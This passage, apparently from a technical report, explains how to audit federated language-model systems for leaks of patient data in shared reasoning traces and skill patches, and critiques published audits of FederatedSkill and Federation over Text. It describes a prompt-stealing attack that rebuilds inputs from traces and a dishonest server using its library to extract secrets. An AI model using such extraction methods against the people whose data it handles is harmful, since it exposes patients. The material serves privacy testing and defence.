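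It also matters whether a client sends its raw reasoning or a distilled version. The experiments in *Federation over Text* suggest that sharing insights can limit direct exposure of the original problems, though they didn't cover broader privacy risks. Distillation alone doesn't reliably remove secrets. Google's interface shows users summaries of Gemini's reasoning instead of the full trace, and Sam and colleagues found that these summaries often contained the password even when the final output didn't. In one example, the model correctly refused to tell a campfire story it was supposed to protect, but the summary mentioned both the story and the password.

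FederatedSkill goes further than plain summarizing by instructing the model to omit task-specific values, and Yang and colleagues checked the resulting patches in a privacy audit. How well such an instruction works may depend on the model. Das and colleagues found that privacy instructions in the prompt helped the most capable models they tested the most, while weaker ones needed additional training. Capable models don't always comply, though. DeepSeek-R1, with more than 600 billion parameters, used placeholders in only about one trace in 20. A hospital that runs a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters on its own machines, as FERA's clients did, can't assume that an instruction that worked on a larger model will work on the smaller one.

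## How to run a named-entity audit

A named-entity audit counts leaked details that anyone with access could look up in the client's files, such as a surname, a date or a job title. Its main result is the leakage rate, the share of private details on the auditor's list that reappear in outgoing messages. Choices made before the rate is calculated can change it more than a hundredfold, so the auditor should publish them with it.

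### Collecting the inputs and the messages

The auditor first needs all the private data in the client model's input. In FERA, this means the worked examples that Quayside's software retrieved for each query, with a note of which patient each one came from. The auditor also needs a complete copy of every outgoing message from every round, including scores, file names and error reports. The software should save both when it sends each message, because a second run may produce different text. The test queries should resemble the ones the hospital expects, since a file can't leak if no query retrieves it.

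The audit has to take place at the hospital because only the hospital holds both sets of text. The published results should give the number and type of leaked entities but not the entities themselves. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, describes an open-source toolkit for removing identifiers from clinical notes that handles this well. Its detectors return only the position and category of each identifier, so its logs never quote a patient's data. The toolkit also stops if any detector fails, which matters in an audit because a crashed detector could otherwise look like one that had found nothing.

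### Listing the private entities

A hospital can fill in much of the list from its database, which holds each patient's name, birthday, address and record number. Other details appear only in free text, such as a daughter's phone number or the date of a fall. The auditor can find these with rules, a trained NER model or a general language model.

Rules are hand-written patterns and word lists, such as a pattern that finds phone numbers or a list of common surnames. Developers train an NER model on notes in which people have marked the names, dates and places, so that it can use context to label new text. A general language model receives the note with an instruction to list the private details.

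Burkin compared these methods on intensive-care nursing notes with 844 identifying details. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) used 100 notes from a children's cancer service, with 5,322 such details. (PHI is protected health information, the American legal term.) In the table, recall is the share of identifying details that a method found, and precision is the share of its findings that were identifying details.

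| Method | Nursing notes (Burkin): recall / precision | Cancer notes (Palacios and colleagues): recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 25.7% / 87.1% | 57.4% / 96.4% |
| General NER model with rules | not tested | 77.3% / 34.4% |
| NER model for medical text | 87.0% / 58.3% | 80.1% / 69.4% |
| Language model | 95.6% / 87.6% | 96.0% / 88.3% |
| Medical NER and language model together | 98.7% / 57.1% | not tested |

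The two columns aren't directly comparable because Burkin counts a detail as found if the software marks any part of it, while Palacios and colleagues count a partly masked detail as missed. Rules probably did better on the cancer notes because 72% of the details there were dates, which follow predictable formats. Still, language models had the highest recall of any single method in both studies.

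Burkin tested the language model Gemma 4 26B, which ran on one graphics card and took about 0.4 seconds per note. Palacios and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Amazon's cloud, under an agreement that the provider would not keep the notes. The local model is the better choice for a data-local system because the patient files stay in the hospital.

NER models need testing on the hospital's own notes. Burkin cites a model that was trained on a different collection of medical records and found only 39% of the names in these nursing notes, while word lists found 97%. Default settings can also produce many false positives. When Burkin ran the open-source tool Presidio with all its detectors on, only 4.9% of the findings were real identifying details. Turning off three general-purpose detectors raised precision to 55.0% and lowered recall by two points.

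Having a person check doubtful entries is a safer way to shorten the list than having the language model check its own findings. When Burkin tried the second method, the model discarded about a quarter of the true details.

Language models also miss identifiers that only local people would recognise. In the cancer notes, these included "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, the names of its buildings and the staff's pager numbers. They accounted for 61 of the 211 details that Sonnet 4.6 missed. After Palacios and colleagues named four such categories in the prompt, the model missed only 13 of the 61. Quayside's auditor could likewise give the model a list of local wards, abbreviations and ferry names.

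Human annotators also miss identifying details. The language models in the same study marked 414 details that the annotators had left out. An expert reviewed 49 of them and confirmed that all were identifying.

### Deciding which entities are private

The raw list will include "warfarin" and "bladder infection", which the hospitals want to share. The auditor therefore labels each entry as private or not before looking at the messages. In their audit of FederatedSkill, Yang and colleagues had a language model do this and calculated the leakage rate only from the entries it labelled sensitive.

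Most American tools follow the Safe Harbor rule of the health privacy law HIPAA, which names 18 kinds of identifier to remove. Burkin's filters, for example, drop ages under 90 and bare years from the list of entities, because the rule lets a hospital keep them. A list made this way would contain the pilot's name but not his age, and probably not his job.

Details of this kind can still identify people. Palacios and colleagues cite a case from Washington State, which released hospital discharge data that omitted patients' names and addresses but included the hospital, diagnosis and attending physician. Researchers compared the data with news reports and matched 35 of 81 named patients to their records. An audit should therefore include quasi-identifiers but count them separately, because a job title alone is usually a less serious leak than a name.

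### Matching the list with the messages

Quayside's file may have "Tomás REYNE" and "12/03/2026" where the trace has "Tomas Reyne" and "12 March". Before searching, the auditor converts both texts to lower case, removes accents, puts dates in one format, and reduces phone numbers to digits. The auditor has to read dates by the hospital's convention, since 12/03 means 12 March in Europe and 3 December in the United States.

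The auditor first searches the converted texts for exact matches, as Ahrend and colleagues did. In code and file names, a whole-word search can miss a name because many search tools treat an underscore as part of a word. A search for "reyne", for example, finds nothing in "reyne_check.py". Splitting file names at underscores, hyphens and capital letters solves this. Short numbers can produce false matches. The pilot's age, 52, would match a dose of 52 mg, so the auditor should count it only in a phrase such as "52-year-old" or "52M".

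A second, looser search finds misspellings, initials and shortened names. It can compare names by edit distance, a common measure that counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another. "Reine" is one change away from "Reyne", but "Payne" is only two away from it, so allowing two changes can produce false matches. To estimate how many, the auditor can run the same search with a list of invented names. If 400 invented names produce three matches, about three of the matches for the 400 real names may also be coincidences.

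An auditor can easily adjust the matching rules, even unintentionally, until the result looks good. Burkin divided the patients into two halves, adjusted the software on one half and took the final results from the other. An auditor can split the data in the same way to avoid tuning the matching rules to the final result.

Even a loose search won't catch a paraphrase, which requires different tests.

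### Subtracting what came from elsewhere

A match shows that a detail appears in both the client's files and its message, but the detail may have come from another source. For example, the doctor's query about warfarin concerns a woman of 70. If the retrieved files include another woman of 70, every trace that repeats the query would count as a leak. The auditor should therefore remove matches on details that were already in the server's original query.

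The server's later drafts need different treatment because they may contain leaked details, such as a harbour pilot mentioned in Quayside's first trace. It is better to record matches with these details as repeats than to subtract them, which would hide the leak in later rounds even though Quayside is still repeating it. The draft can also distort an audit at another hospital. If Northgate once treated the pilot and now copies his job from the draft, the audit will find the job on Northgate's list even though Quayside leaked it.

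The auditor also has to subtract public information, judging each statement as a whole. If Quayside's patients include the town's mayor, the mayor's name is public but the mayor's warfarin prescription is not. In doubtful cases, the auditor can use the EDPB's test and run the query again without the patient's file, preferably several times, because the model's output varies.

### Why scanning the messages alone is misleading

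A quicker method is to run NER on the outgoing messages and count everything it labels. The auditor then never has to open the private files. But suppose that Quayside sends this trace:

> "By the Cockcroft-Gault formula, her kidneys are weak, and she has Parkinson's disease. A harbour pilot bled within five days. Choose another antibiotic."

Cockcroft and Gault devised a formula for estimating kidney function, and Parkinson described the disease named after him. An NER model could easily label all three as people and overlook the pilot, who is the only patient in the trace. The audit would then report three leaked names, none of which belongs to a patient.

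*Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) measures this kind of error with harmless phrases that resemble private data. Presidio wrongly removed 41.4% of these phrases, and OpenMed, an NER model for medical text, removed 58.3%. For medical terms that contain a person's name, the figures were 39.6% and 61.9%. The phrases were designed to cause errors, so the error rate in ordinary text should be lower. A rule-based system removed almost none of the harmless phrases, but it missed many professions and many names that weren't in its word lists. Legal text contains similar phrases. For example, a trace that cites *Donoghue v Stevenson* contains two surnames, but they come from a famous 1932 case.

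Detectors also miss many real leaks in reasoning text. Ahrend and colleagues tested several on the output of six models. Average recall was 41% for rules, 56% for the NER model GLiNER2, and 85% for the language model Claude Opus. The rules did badly partly because they had no patterns for names or jobs. Every detector did poorly on text from DeepSeek-R1. On a measure that combines recall and precision and gives more weight to risky details, Opus scored above 0.99 out of 1 on text from Llama and Mixtral but only 0.256 on text from DeepSeek-R1. Ahrend and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1 rewords private details in its long reasoning. A list made from the client's files helps with names that appear unchanged, because the auditor's software can search for known strings without having to recognise them as names.

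Scanning the messages alone also doesn't show what fraction of the private names leaked. Three names found in 300 messages could be three of four private names or three of 4,000.

The scan is still useful as a second check. The auditor can look up each flagged detail in the client's files. If a private detail appears there but not on the list, the first extraction missed it.

### A worked example

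Suppose that Quayside answers 100 test queries over three rounds, which makes 300 outgoing messages. Its software retrieves the files of 40 patients, and the auditor lists 400 private entities in them, ten per patient. After matching and subtraction, six of the 400 have reappeared. Each entity counts once, however often the messages repeat it. The leakage rate is

6 / 400 = 1.5%

The leak rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. If Quayside has 8,000 patients with ten entities each and the auditor counts all 80,000 entities, the same six leaks give a rate of 0.0075%. That figure is also correct, but most of those entities never entered the model's input and so had no chance to leak. The 1.5% rate is more informative about how the model handles private text.

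With so few leaks, chance has a large effect on the result. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. For an observed rate p among n entities, it runs between

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 6 out of 400, the interval is about 0.7% to 3.2%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare events. With no leaks at all it would run from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had proved that leaks were impossible.

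Next, the auditor breaks the result down by type.

| Type of entity | Checked | Leaked | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 80 | 1 | 1.3% | 0.2% to 6.7% |
| Record and phone numbers | 80 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4.6% |
| Dates | 140 | 2 | 1.4% | 0.4% to 5.1% |
| Places | 60 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 6.0% |
| Jobs | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | 2.6% to 19.9% |
| All | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 0.7% to 3.2% |

In this invented case, half the leaks are jobs, although jobs make up only a tenth of the list. An audit of only names and numbers would have found one leak in 160 (0.6%).

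The six leaked entities belong to five patients, because both the pilot's job and the date of his bleed leaked. That is 12.5% of the 40 patients, with an interval of 5.5% to 26.1%. This figure is more relevant to patients than the 1.5% of entities that leaked, since each patient has ten details at risk and one may be enough to identify them.

Counting by patient also matters for the confidence interval. The Wilson formula treats each entity as an independent trial, but a trace that reveals the pilot's job is more likely to reveal the date of his bleed as well. This makes little difference with six leaks among five patients. If all six came from the pilot, the formula would still give 0.7% to 3.2%, although the auditor would have seen leaks from only one patient. Burkin therefore resamples whole patients. In the example, a computer would draw 40 patients at random from the 40, allowing repeats,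 and recalculate the leakage rate. The middle 95% of the results from 1,000 such draws would form the interval, which is about 0% to 4.5% when all six leaks come from one patient.

Finally, the auditor reports the round in which each entity first appeared. If three appeared in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, auditing only the first round would have given a rate of 0.75%, half the rate across all three rounds.

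### Correcting for what the extractor missed

The interval covers chance but not errors in the list. Suppose the extraction found only 85% of the private entities. The 400 on the list are then part of a true total of about 471, and nobody has searched the messages for the other 71. The true leakage rate is

recall × rate among found entities + (1 − recall) × rate among missed entities

If the missed entities leak at 10%, the true rate is 0.85 × 1.5% + 0.15 × 10% ≈ 2.8%, nearly double the reported rate. If half of them leak, it is 8.8%, far outside the interval.

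Entities that the extractor misses plausibly leak more often than those it finds. Extractors tend to miss nicknames, local abbreviations and jobs, and a model told to remove identifiers may well overlook the same things. To measure this, a nurse could read a few patients' files in full and mark every private detail. The auditor would then search the messages for the details that the extractor missed.

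False entries on the list distort the rate in the other direction, making it too low. If only 58% of the 400 entries were private, roughly the precision of Burkin's medical NER model, six leaks among those 230 or so entities would be a rate of 2.6%. Dividing by all 400 entries would give 1.5%.

The error is harder to notice if the hospital uses the same NER model for both protection and auditing. *SecureGate* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a federated system whose clients can use NER to mask private details before they train the add-on they share. If an auditor made the list with the same NER model, any name the model missed would stay in the training text and be absent from the list, so the audit would not detect a leak of that name.

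Shaaban and Elmahallawy instead measured leakage with attacks, on data that included cases from the European Court of Human Rights. One of their measures was extraction recall, the share of private details an attacker recovers, which their system reduced by a factor of up to 17 for unauthorised users. High recall is good for a detector but bad for a system under attack, so readers of privacy papers need to know which recall a table reports.

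### Canaries and zero leaks

The auditor can avoid extraction errors by inventing the private details, known as canaries. A canary might be a patient named Odalys Fenwright with the record number QX-58213. The name has to be unusual enough that a model wouldn't produce it by chance, but otherwise it should look like any other name in the files. The auditor should plant the canary in a test copy of the database, so that no doctor acts on a false record.

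In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) trace the use of canaries to a 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues, who planted artificial sentences in training data to see whether a model would memorise them. Bossy and colleagues instead used medical records as canaries, and added them to the training data of three federated clients. They counted both exact copies and near copies, using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, to identify the near copies. They found significantly more near copies, so an audit that accepts only exact matches will miss some leaks.

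They also tested the models before training as a control, and the models reproduced fewer than 0.06% of the test sequences word for word. Nearly all the copying they saw later must therefore have come from training. An auditor of generated text can get a similar control by running the queries once before planting the canaries.

If no canary leaks, the auditor can still calculate how high the true leakage rate might be. When each canary leaks with probability p, the chance of seeing no leak among n independent canaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

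p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 100 canaries and no leaks, the true rate could still be about 3%. The auditor needs 299 canaries with no leaks to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Yang and colleagues ran a canary test on FederatedSkill. They planted six invented details, including two names, a staff number and an e-mail address, in nine records of an agent's work. The client's model then wrote a patch from each record. None of the details appeared in any patch. With zero leaks in 54 checks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 5.4%.

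That bound assumes 54 independent trials. A model that follows its privacy instructions for one detail in a patch will probably follow them for the other five. If each patch counts as a single trial, n is 9 and the upper bound rises to 28%. One canary, the project code "PROJ-CONFIDENTIAL-70", is also labelled as confidential, so a model can easily recognise it as secret, whereas the pilot's job has no such label.

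In a system that retrieves examples, the auditor also has to check which canaries reached the model. If Quayside plants 300 and its software retrieves only 60 of them, the number of trials is 60, and the upper bound is 4.9% instead of 1%.

### FERA's audit and its reviewers

Wang and colleagues included an NER-based audit in the FERA paper. One reviewer called it useful but objected that it "only detects certain explicit identifiers" and could miss information such as sensitive attributes specific to one field. Another said the audit was not enough to support strong privacy claims.

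Wang and colleagues conceded these limits and replied that they had followed earlier work on federated language models, which mainly relies on such audits. For truly private data, they suggested combining FERA with differential privacy, secure aggregation, cleaning of the traces or a filter before transmission. The reviews and replies discuss what the audit can detect, but they don't name the NER tool or give a leakage rate or any other evidence of how often FERA's traces leak names.

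Wang and colleagues cite as a precedent a study by Green and colleagues, who used invented user profiles and so had a complete list of the private details in every prompt. FERA's benchmarks provide no comparable list, because the clients' "private" data are mathematics problems and exam questions. The people in a mathematics problem are usually invented, and a name in a physics question is likely to be that of a famous scientist, such as Newton. A low leakage rate on such data might only mean that there was little private information to leak, and a high rate might come from counting the names of famous scientists as leaks.

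The invented names could serve as weak canaries, though. If a client's private example is about a girl called Priya who sells lemonade, and Priya turns up in a trace about train timetables, the model may well have copied her name from the example. But a third reviewer noted that the models' original training had already covered the knowledge in these benchmarks, so the name might have come from there. Priya also has little bearing on a train's arrival time, whereas the pilot's bleed is evidence for the advice about antibiotics, so a benchmark audit probably understates what a hospital's traces would leak. Artificial patient files with known identifiers, like the notes in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction*, would make a fairer test without putting real patients at risk.

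## Two published leakage audits, read closely

FERA's reviewers had no leakage rate to discuss, but two other text-sharing systems from 2026 have published leakage figures. Yang and colleagues found about 5% of the sensitive details from clients' logs in the messages that FederatedSkill sends. *Federation over Text* describes an attacker who tried to rebuild clients' inputs from their reasoning traces and mostly failed. A designer could copy parts of either test, but what the headline numbers mean depends on details in the appendices.

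### What a skill patch carries

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that a software agent can reuse. The patch that a FederatedSkill client sends is an edit to its library of skills. Before writing the patch, the client's language model reads the existing skills, the outcome of the task and a shortened copy of the agent's log.

*SkillFlow* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used, which has 166 office tasks in 20 families. AI agents built the tasks and people checked them, so the logs contain no real client records. The paper also prints a complete patch by Claude Opus 4.6. The patch's task was to fill in a spreadsheet about patient flow at six hospitals, with the source records in rows 21 to 38 and the years in row 10. The patch leaves out the hospital network's name and the patient figures, but its example formulas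 still point to those rows, and one of its commands contains the path of the task's output file.

The prompt barred the model from including "task-specific filled values, IDs, or one-off outputs" unless they belonged in a reusable template. The model apparently treated the formulas as a template. Yang and colleagues list almost the same rule among their system's privacy protections, but in SkillFlow its purpose was to make skills reusable. Both aims often require removing the same details, since a patient's name is no help with the next task, but they conflict when a private detail is useful. A cell range left in a script is harmless, but the INR of 6.3 from the harbour pilot's blood test could be left in for the same reason.

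### How the audit counts leaks

Yang and colleagues audited 54 patches, from three clients over three rounds in each of six task families. They assumed an honest-but-curious server or client that reads the patch but never sees the log. A language model listed the entities in each log and labelled each one sensitive, task-necessary or neutral. "Inventory", for example, counts as task-necessary, because it is hard to write a stock-keeping skill without the word. The audit covers only the 1,123 entities labelled sensitive, about 21 per patch.

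The Sensitive Entity Leakage Rate (SELR) of a text C is

SELR(C) = |{e ∈ E : leak(e, C)}| / |E|

where E is the set of sensitive entities from a log. An entity e counts as leaked if C contains it word for word, or if two language models from different providers both judge that C reveals it.

Yang and colleagues applied the formula to the patches and, for comparison, to several other texts. One is a naive summary of the log, written by a language model that was not told to generalise. Another is a patch from an unrelated task family, which should reveal nothing. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

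| Text checked | Entities revealed, of 1,123 | SELR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 1,123 | 100% | not given |
| Naive summary | 584 | 52.0% | 49.1% to 54.9% |
| Public task description | 253 | 22.5% | 20.2% to 25.1% |
| Outgoing patch | 57 | 5.08% | 3.9% to 6.5% |
| Client's library after the last round | 35 | 3.12% | 2.3% to 4.3% |
| Merged update from the server | 1 | 0.09% | 0.02% to 0.5% |
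| Unrelated patch | 1 | 0.09% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

Judges improve on plain string matching because they can recognise paraphrases. Requiring both judges to agree reduces false alarms but also misses more real leaks. If each judge noticed 80% of paraphrased leaks, independently of the other, both would notice only 64%. The comparison texts don't measure how many leaks the judges missed. The unrelated patch shows only that the judges seldom see a leak where there is none, and the raw log scores 100% only because every entity on the list was taken from it and matches word for word. An auditor could measure the missed leaks by giving the judges paraphrases of known secrets and counting how many they catch.

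### What the 5% means

The public task description reveals 253 of the "sensitive" entities, more than four times as many as the patches do. Yang and colleagues call this the floor, meaning what anybody could learn without seeing a patch. A patch can score below the floor because a general skill can omit details in one task's description. But more than a fifth of the listed entities were already public, so the extractor must have used the label "sensitive" loosely. Some of the 253 may be file paths, which are one of the extractor's entity types and appear in SkillFlow's task descriptions.

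A better measure would count only the 870 entities that the public description doesn't reveal. The leakage rate would then be 57 / 870 = 6.6% if none of the 57 leaked entities were public, and zero if all of them were. The published figures are compatible with any rate in that range, so a hospital can't tell from the 5.08% whether these patches leaked dozens of non-public entities or none.

The denominator may also be too large because the extractor processed each log in full, while the model that wrote the patch received only the first step and the most recent ones, with long tool outputs cut short. An entity from the missing parts had almost no chance to leak. If half of the 1,123 entities were in those parts, the leakage rate among the rest would be about 10%.

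The 57 leaks also average about one per patch. A few patches could account for most of them, but a client that sends a patch after every task should expect regular leaks.

Most of what leaked was constants, which the audit calls magic numbers and which leaked at a rate of 12.1%. Filenames, bank accounts, dates and prices never appeared in a patch, although the naive summaries revealed 80% to 100% of them. Yang and colleagues regard the constants as less critical, and in office tasks they probably are. In another of their experiments, such a constant passed from a client's task into a shared rule. The client was given a planning task that combined the starting backlog and the first week's demand into a single total, and it wrote a rule for separating them. The rule named week 4, which was the first week in that task. The server kept the rule when it merged the next round's patches, and the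 client replaced "week 4" with "first period" only in the round after that.

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between 52.0% and 5.08% directly to their instruction to leave out specific values, not to the way language models condense text. Their comparison can't separate the two. The naive summary was meant to stay close to the wording of the log, while a patch is a set of instructions for future tasks, so it would contain fewer names and numbers even if the prompt didn't ask to leave them out. Running the same patch-writing prompt with and without that request would show how much it reduces leakage.

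### After the server merges the patches

Yang and colleagues cite the 0.09% for merged updates when they describe leakage as near baseline. This figure is surprisingly low. Under its published instructions, the server should apply a patch whole if it comes from a fully successful task, and the clients in this run solved 45.8% of their tasks. If the audited families were typical, and successful tasks leaked as much as failed ones, about 26 of the 57 entities should have passed into the updates. Only one did, and the paper doesn't explain why.

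How the test is defined may matter more. According to the paper's notation, Yang and colleagues took the entities from client i's log and looked for them in the update that the server returned to that same client. Returning details from Quayside's files to Quayside harms nobody, but sending them to Eastfield in an update does, and the 0.09% may not cover that case.

Leakage between clients would be hard to measure in this benchmark because all three clients worked through the same task families, so a detail in one client's library could have come from its own log. Yang and colleagues do describe a different run in which the server copied a file written by one client into a second client's library. The file was a table of field names from the first client's earlier tasks, such as "closed_departments" and "retired_schools". They discuss the case because the second client relied on the file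 in a task about data-centre hardware, which the table didn't cover, and used the wrong field names. Among real organisations, the recipient would also learn from such a table what kind of work the other client had been doing.

The library that a client holds after the last round reveals 35 of the 1,123 entities (3.12%), far more than a single merged update, because it also keeps material from earlier rounds. The same constant can also recur in several tasks of a family, so it may have entered the library in a round that the audit didn't sample. The 3.12% figure is more useful for assessing the risk of a stolen library, and it also matters for the server, whose merging agent can read every client's library in full.

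### Rebuilding the task, and the canaries

Counting entities is a poor way to tell whether a patch reveals what the client was working on. Yang and colleagues therefore gave a language model only the patch and asked it to reconstruct the original task description. They scored each reconstruction by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the true description. Reconstructions from the patches scored 0.532, compared with 0.357 from patches of a different family and 0.799 from naive summaries.

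They write that the patch gives away minimally more than an unrelated patch would. On their own scale, though, it lies at

(0.532 − 0.357) / (0.799 − 0.357) ≈ 0.40

which is 40% of the way from the lower reference to the upper. Cosine similarity doesn't measure information in equal steps, so this isn't 40% of the secret, but "minimally more" is hard to defend.

The extra similarity may not mean that the patch leaks anything new. The server groups patches by task family, so it already knows that a patch concerns, say, compensation planning. A guess that named only the right kind of work would still score higher than one based on an unrelated family. Patches from other tasks in the same family would make a fairer lower reference. If they also scored about 0.53, the patch would reveal little beyond the family.

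For the canary test, Yang and colleagues planted each of the six invented details in three places in a log: the task prompt, the agent's reasoning and the output of a tool. They counted a leak if the detail appeared word for word or if a single judge, Claude Sonnet, detected it in the patch. This rule makes the test stricter on the system than the main audit. They found no leaks in 54 checks, but the test has several weaknesses, including the small sample.

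All nine logs come from compensation planning, a task family in which no client solved any task in the main comparisons. A patch about a failed attempt may contain fewer worked examples than one about a success, or more of the details that caused the failure. The canaries were also irrelevant to the work. A staff number doesn't help anyone model salaries, so a patch-writing model would tend to drop it even without a privacy rule, whereas the constants that leaked in the main audit were presumably useful. A harder test would plant a secret that the solution depends on, such as an invented patient's threshold that a script needs to pass.

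### An attempt to rebuild inputs from traces

The system in *Federation over Text* (FoT) shares a different kind of text. After solving a task, an agent reflects on what worked and writes short traces, each describing a technique, when to use it and often the steps. The server groups related traces and merges them into a library of general insights, about 25 on average in the tests with everyday tasks. Agents are prompted to write techniques that apply to similar problems, with no mention of privacy. As in FederatedSkill, any protection comes from the effort to write something reusable.

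The attack in the FoT privacy test comes from *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Sha and Zhang, 2024), which aimed to recover a user's prompt from a model's answer. In the original attack, a classifier first predicts whether the prompt was a direct question, a request to play a role, or a question with worked examples. ChatGPT then proposes a question that could have produced the answer, and the attacker adds a role or invented examples to match the predicted type. In the FoT test, the attacker used Gemini 3.6 Flash, received the traces from 23 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post or searching e-mails, and refined its guesses over three rounds.

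The main score is the token F1, which measures how many tokens the rebuilt input shares with the original:

F1 = 2 × shared tokens / (tokens in the original + tokens in the reconstruction)

*Federation over Text* also reports how many items of personal information leaked, based on a manual check of the 23 tasks. It applies the same tests to other methods of reusing agents' experience, three of which (ExpeL, CORAL and AWM) share raw logs, in whole or in part.

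| What the client shares | Token F1 | Personal items leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | 67.8% | 26 |
| ExpeL | 59.3% | 8 |
| CORAL | 56.8% | 0 |
| AWM | 49.4% | 5 |
| FederatedSkill | 20.3% | 11 |
| FoT | 16.4% | 0 |

FoT's traces clearly reveal less of the original wording than raw transcripts do. The paper's main text summarizes the result as an F1 below 0.25 with no personal information leaked. However, a low F1 is weak evidence of privacy. Suppose a 300-word input contains the pilot's file, and an attacker reconstructs only "Harbour pilot on warfarin bled five days after starting co-trimoxazole". If all ten words also occur in the input, the F1 is 20 / 310, or 0.065, although the attacker has learned everything that matters.

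An example from Sha and Zhang shows the same problem in a real attack. A user asked "Where do movies find newborn babies?" and guessed that they might be fake or that some mother had lent hers. The attacker's reconstruction was "How are newborn babies portrayed in movies and television shows?" The user's full prompt has 25 words and the reconstruction has 10. They share four, which gives an F1 of 23%. By the FoT test's standard, this would count as a failed attack, even though the attacker knows what the user was curious about.

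*Federation over Text* cites Sha and Zhang for the view that a successful reconstruction typically needs a similarity above 60%. That threshold doesn't transfer to token F1, because Sha and Zhang used sentence embeddings to compare the meanings of whole texts, and two sentences can score high with few words in common. The threshold doesn't hold in their own study either. Direct questions scored about 0.8, but prompts with worked examples scored only 0.50 to 0.56, and Sha and Zhang still counted those attacks as successful because the stolen prompts produced similar answers.

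The attacker also guessed the type of prompt correctly for only three of the 23 tasks (13%), while random guessing among three types would get about a third right. A score that far below chance suggests that the attacker kept mistaking one type for another, perhaps because a trace about a reusable technique looks like the answer to a direct question. The low score doesn't mean that the traces carry no information about the input.

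The table also shows that higher token overlap doesn't always mean more personal leaks. CORAL's F1 is nearly three times FederatedSkill's, yet the check found no personal items for CORAL and 11 for FederatedSkill. A system can rewrite almost all of the text and still keep the names, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

Those 11 items are the best available check on FederatedSkill's canary result. If the 26 items from the raw transcripts are the full set, FederatedSkill leaked 42% of them. A competing group got this result by running the system on tasks it wasn't designed for, and its paper doesn't list the items. Even so, finding no leaks in nine compensation logs evidently doesn't guarantee that there will be none in e-mails and blog posts. The same caution applies to FoT's own result of zero leaks, which comes from only 23 tasks.

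### Counting shared four-word sequences

The other FoT test looks for copied text. *Federation over Text* breaks all the original problems into overlapping sequences of four tokens, does the same with the traces and with the insight library, and compares the resulting sets by their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Scores range from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. On the everyday tasks, the traces scored 0.006 against the problems, and the library scored 0.000 against the problems and answers. On exam questions from many fields, the figures were 0.010 and 0.000. CORAL's messages scored 0.498 on the exam questions, so the test detects wholesale copying. The test was partly meant to check that agents weren't simply looking up the answers in the library, and it works reasonably well for that.

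The score is much less sensitive to a single leaked sentence. The exam test used 2,500 questions. If they average 100 tokens each, they contain about 250,000 four-token sequences. Copying a 20-token sentence about the pilot word for word into the library adds 17 shared sequences and raises the score by about 0.00007, which rounds to 0.000. Even a 5,000-token library copied entirely from the questions could score no more than 0.02, because the questions are so much longer. Dividing the number of shared sequences by the number in the library alone would avoid this, and the fully copied library would then score 1.

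A trace can reveal a person's name whether or not it shares a four-word sequence with their file. "Tomas Reyne" is two words, so it could appear in a new sentence without any such overlap.

### Where the audits differ and what neither tried

*Federation over Text* acknowledges that its experiments don't establish a general privacy guarantee and that traces can still reveal the topic or structure of a task. Its example is a trace that mentions a file called "ai blog.txt", which suggests that the user was writing about AI. The attacker's closest guesses also included "humanized blog.txt", which presumably refers to AI-written text reworked to sound human. A professional writer might want to hide that.

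Neither file name counts as personal information, so the FoT test records no leak. In FederatedSkill's audit, Yang and colleagues treat filenames as one of the most serious categories. The two audits also differ on project names. Another trace in the FoT paper, from an e-mail task, includes advice to select e-mails with "Project Alpha" in their filenames. If that was the project in the client's e-mails, the trace revealed its name to the server. Yang and colleagues planted a project code as one of their six canaries and would have counted its appearance as a leak. To compare the two systems' results, a hospital would therefore have to choose one list of private details and run both systems on the same files.

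Yang and colleagues' entity count is probably the stronger design, because it starts from a list of what was in the logs and includes an unrelated patch as a control. FoT's test adds an attacker and compares several systems under the same conditions. Together, the two audits give fairly good evidence that text written for reuse contains fewer names and less copied wording than a transcript or a plain summary. Yang and colleagues warn in a section on risks that organisations may trust such empirical results too much, although their introduction describes client privacy as strictly preserved.

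In both tests, the attacker had no outside knowledge, though a server operator or a local nurse would have some. Neither attacker combined messages from several rounds, although FederatedSkill's server stores notes on each client for this kind of long-term comparison. Yang and colleagues' audit covers the text of the patches but not the rewards sent with them. Other kinds of inference, such as whether a particular patient was in the data, require separate tests.

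Both papers also assume an honest server. The server in these systems doesn't choose the tasks, so its operator can't question a client directly, as FERA's operator could. But the server writes the library that goes into every agent's input, and FoT's prompt instructs agents to apply the library's insights actively. A dishonest operator could therefore use the library to draw out private details, much as FERA's operator could use drafts.

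## Testing for leaks that contain no identifier

Suppose that an entity audit finds no name, address, record number or calendar date in this trace from Quayside:

> "A patient in their sixties from the port, with myasthenia gravis, spent the night of the March storm on a ventilator after two doses of ciprofloxacin. Choose another antibiotic."

Myasthenia gravis is a rare disease that weakens the muscles, including those used for breathing, and ciprofloxacin can make it worse. The advice is good, but each detail about the patient rules out most of the people the patient could be. The rates in this count are invented.

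| Detail | Share of those remaining | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the region the three hospitals serve | | 900,000 |
| Lives in the port | 1 in 15 | 60,000 |
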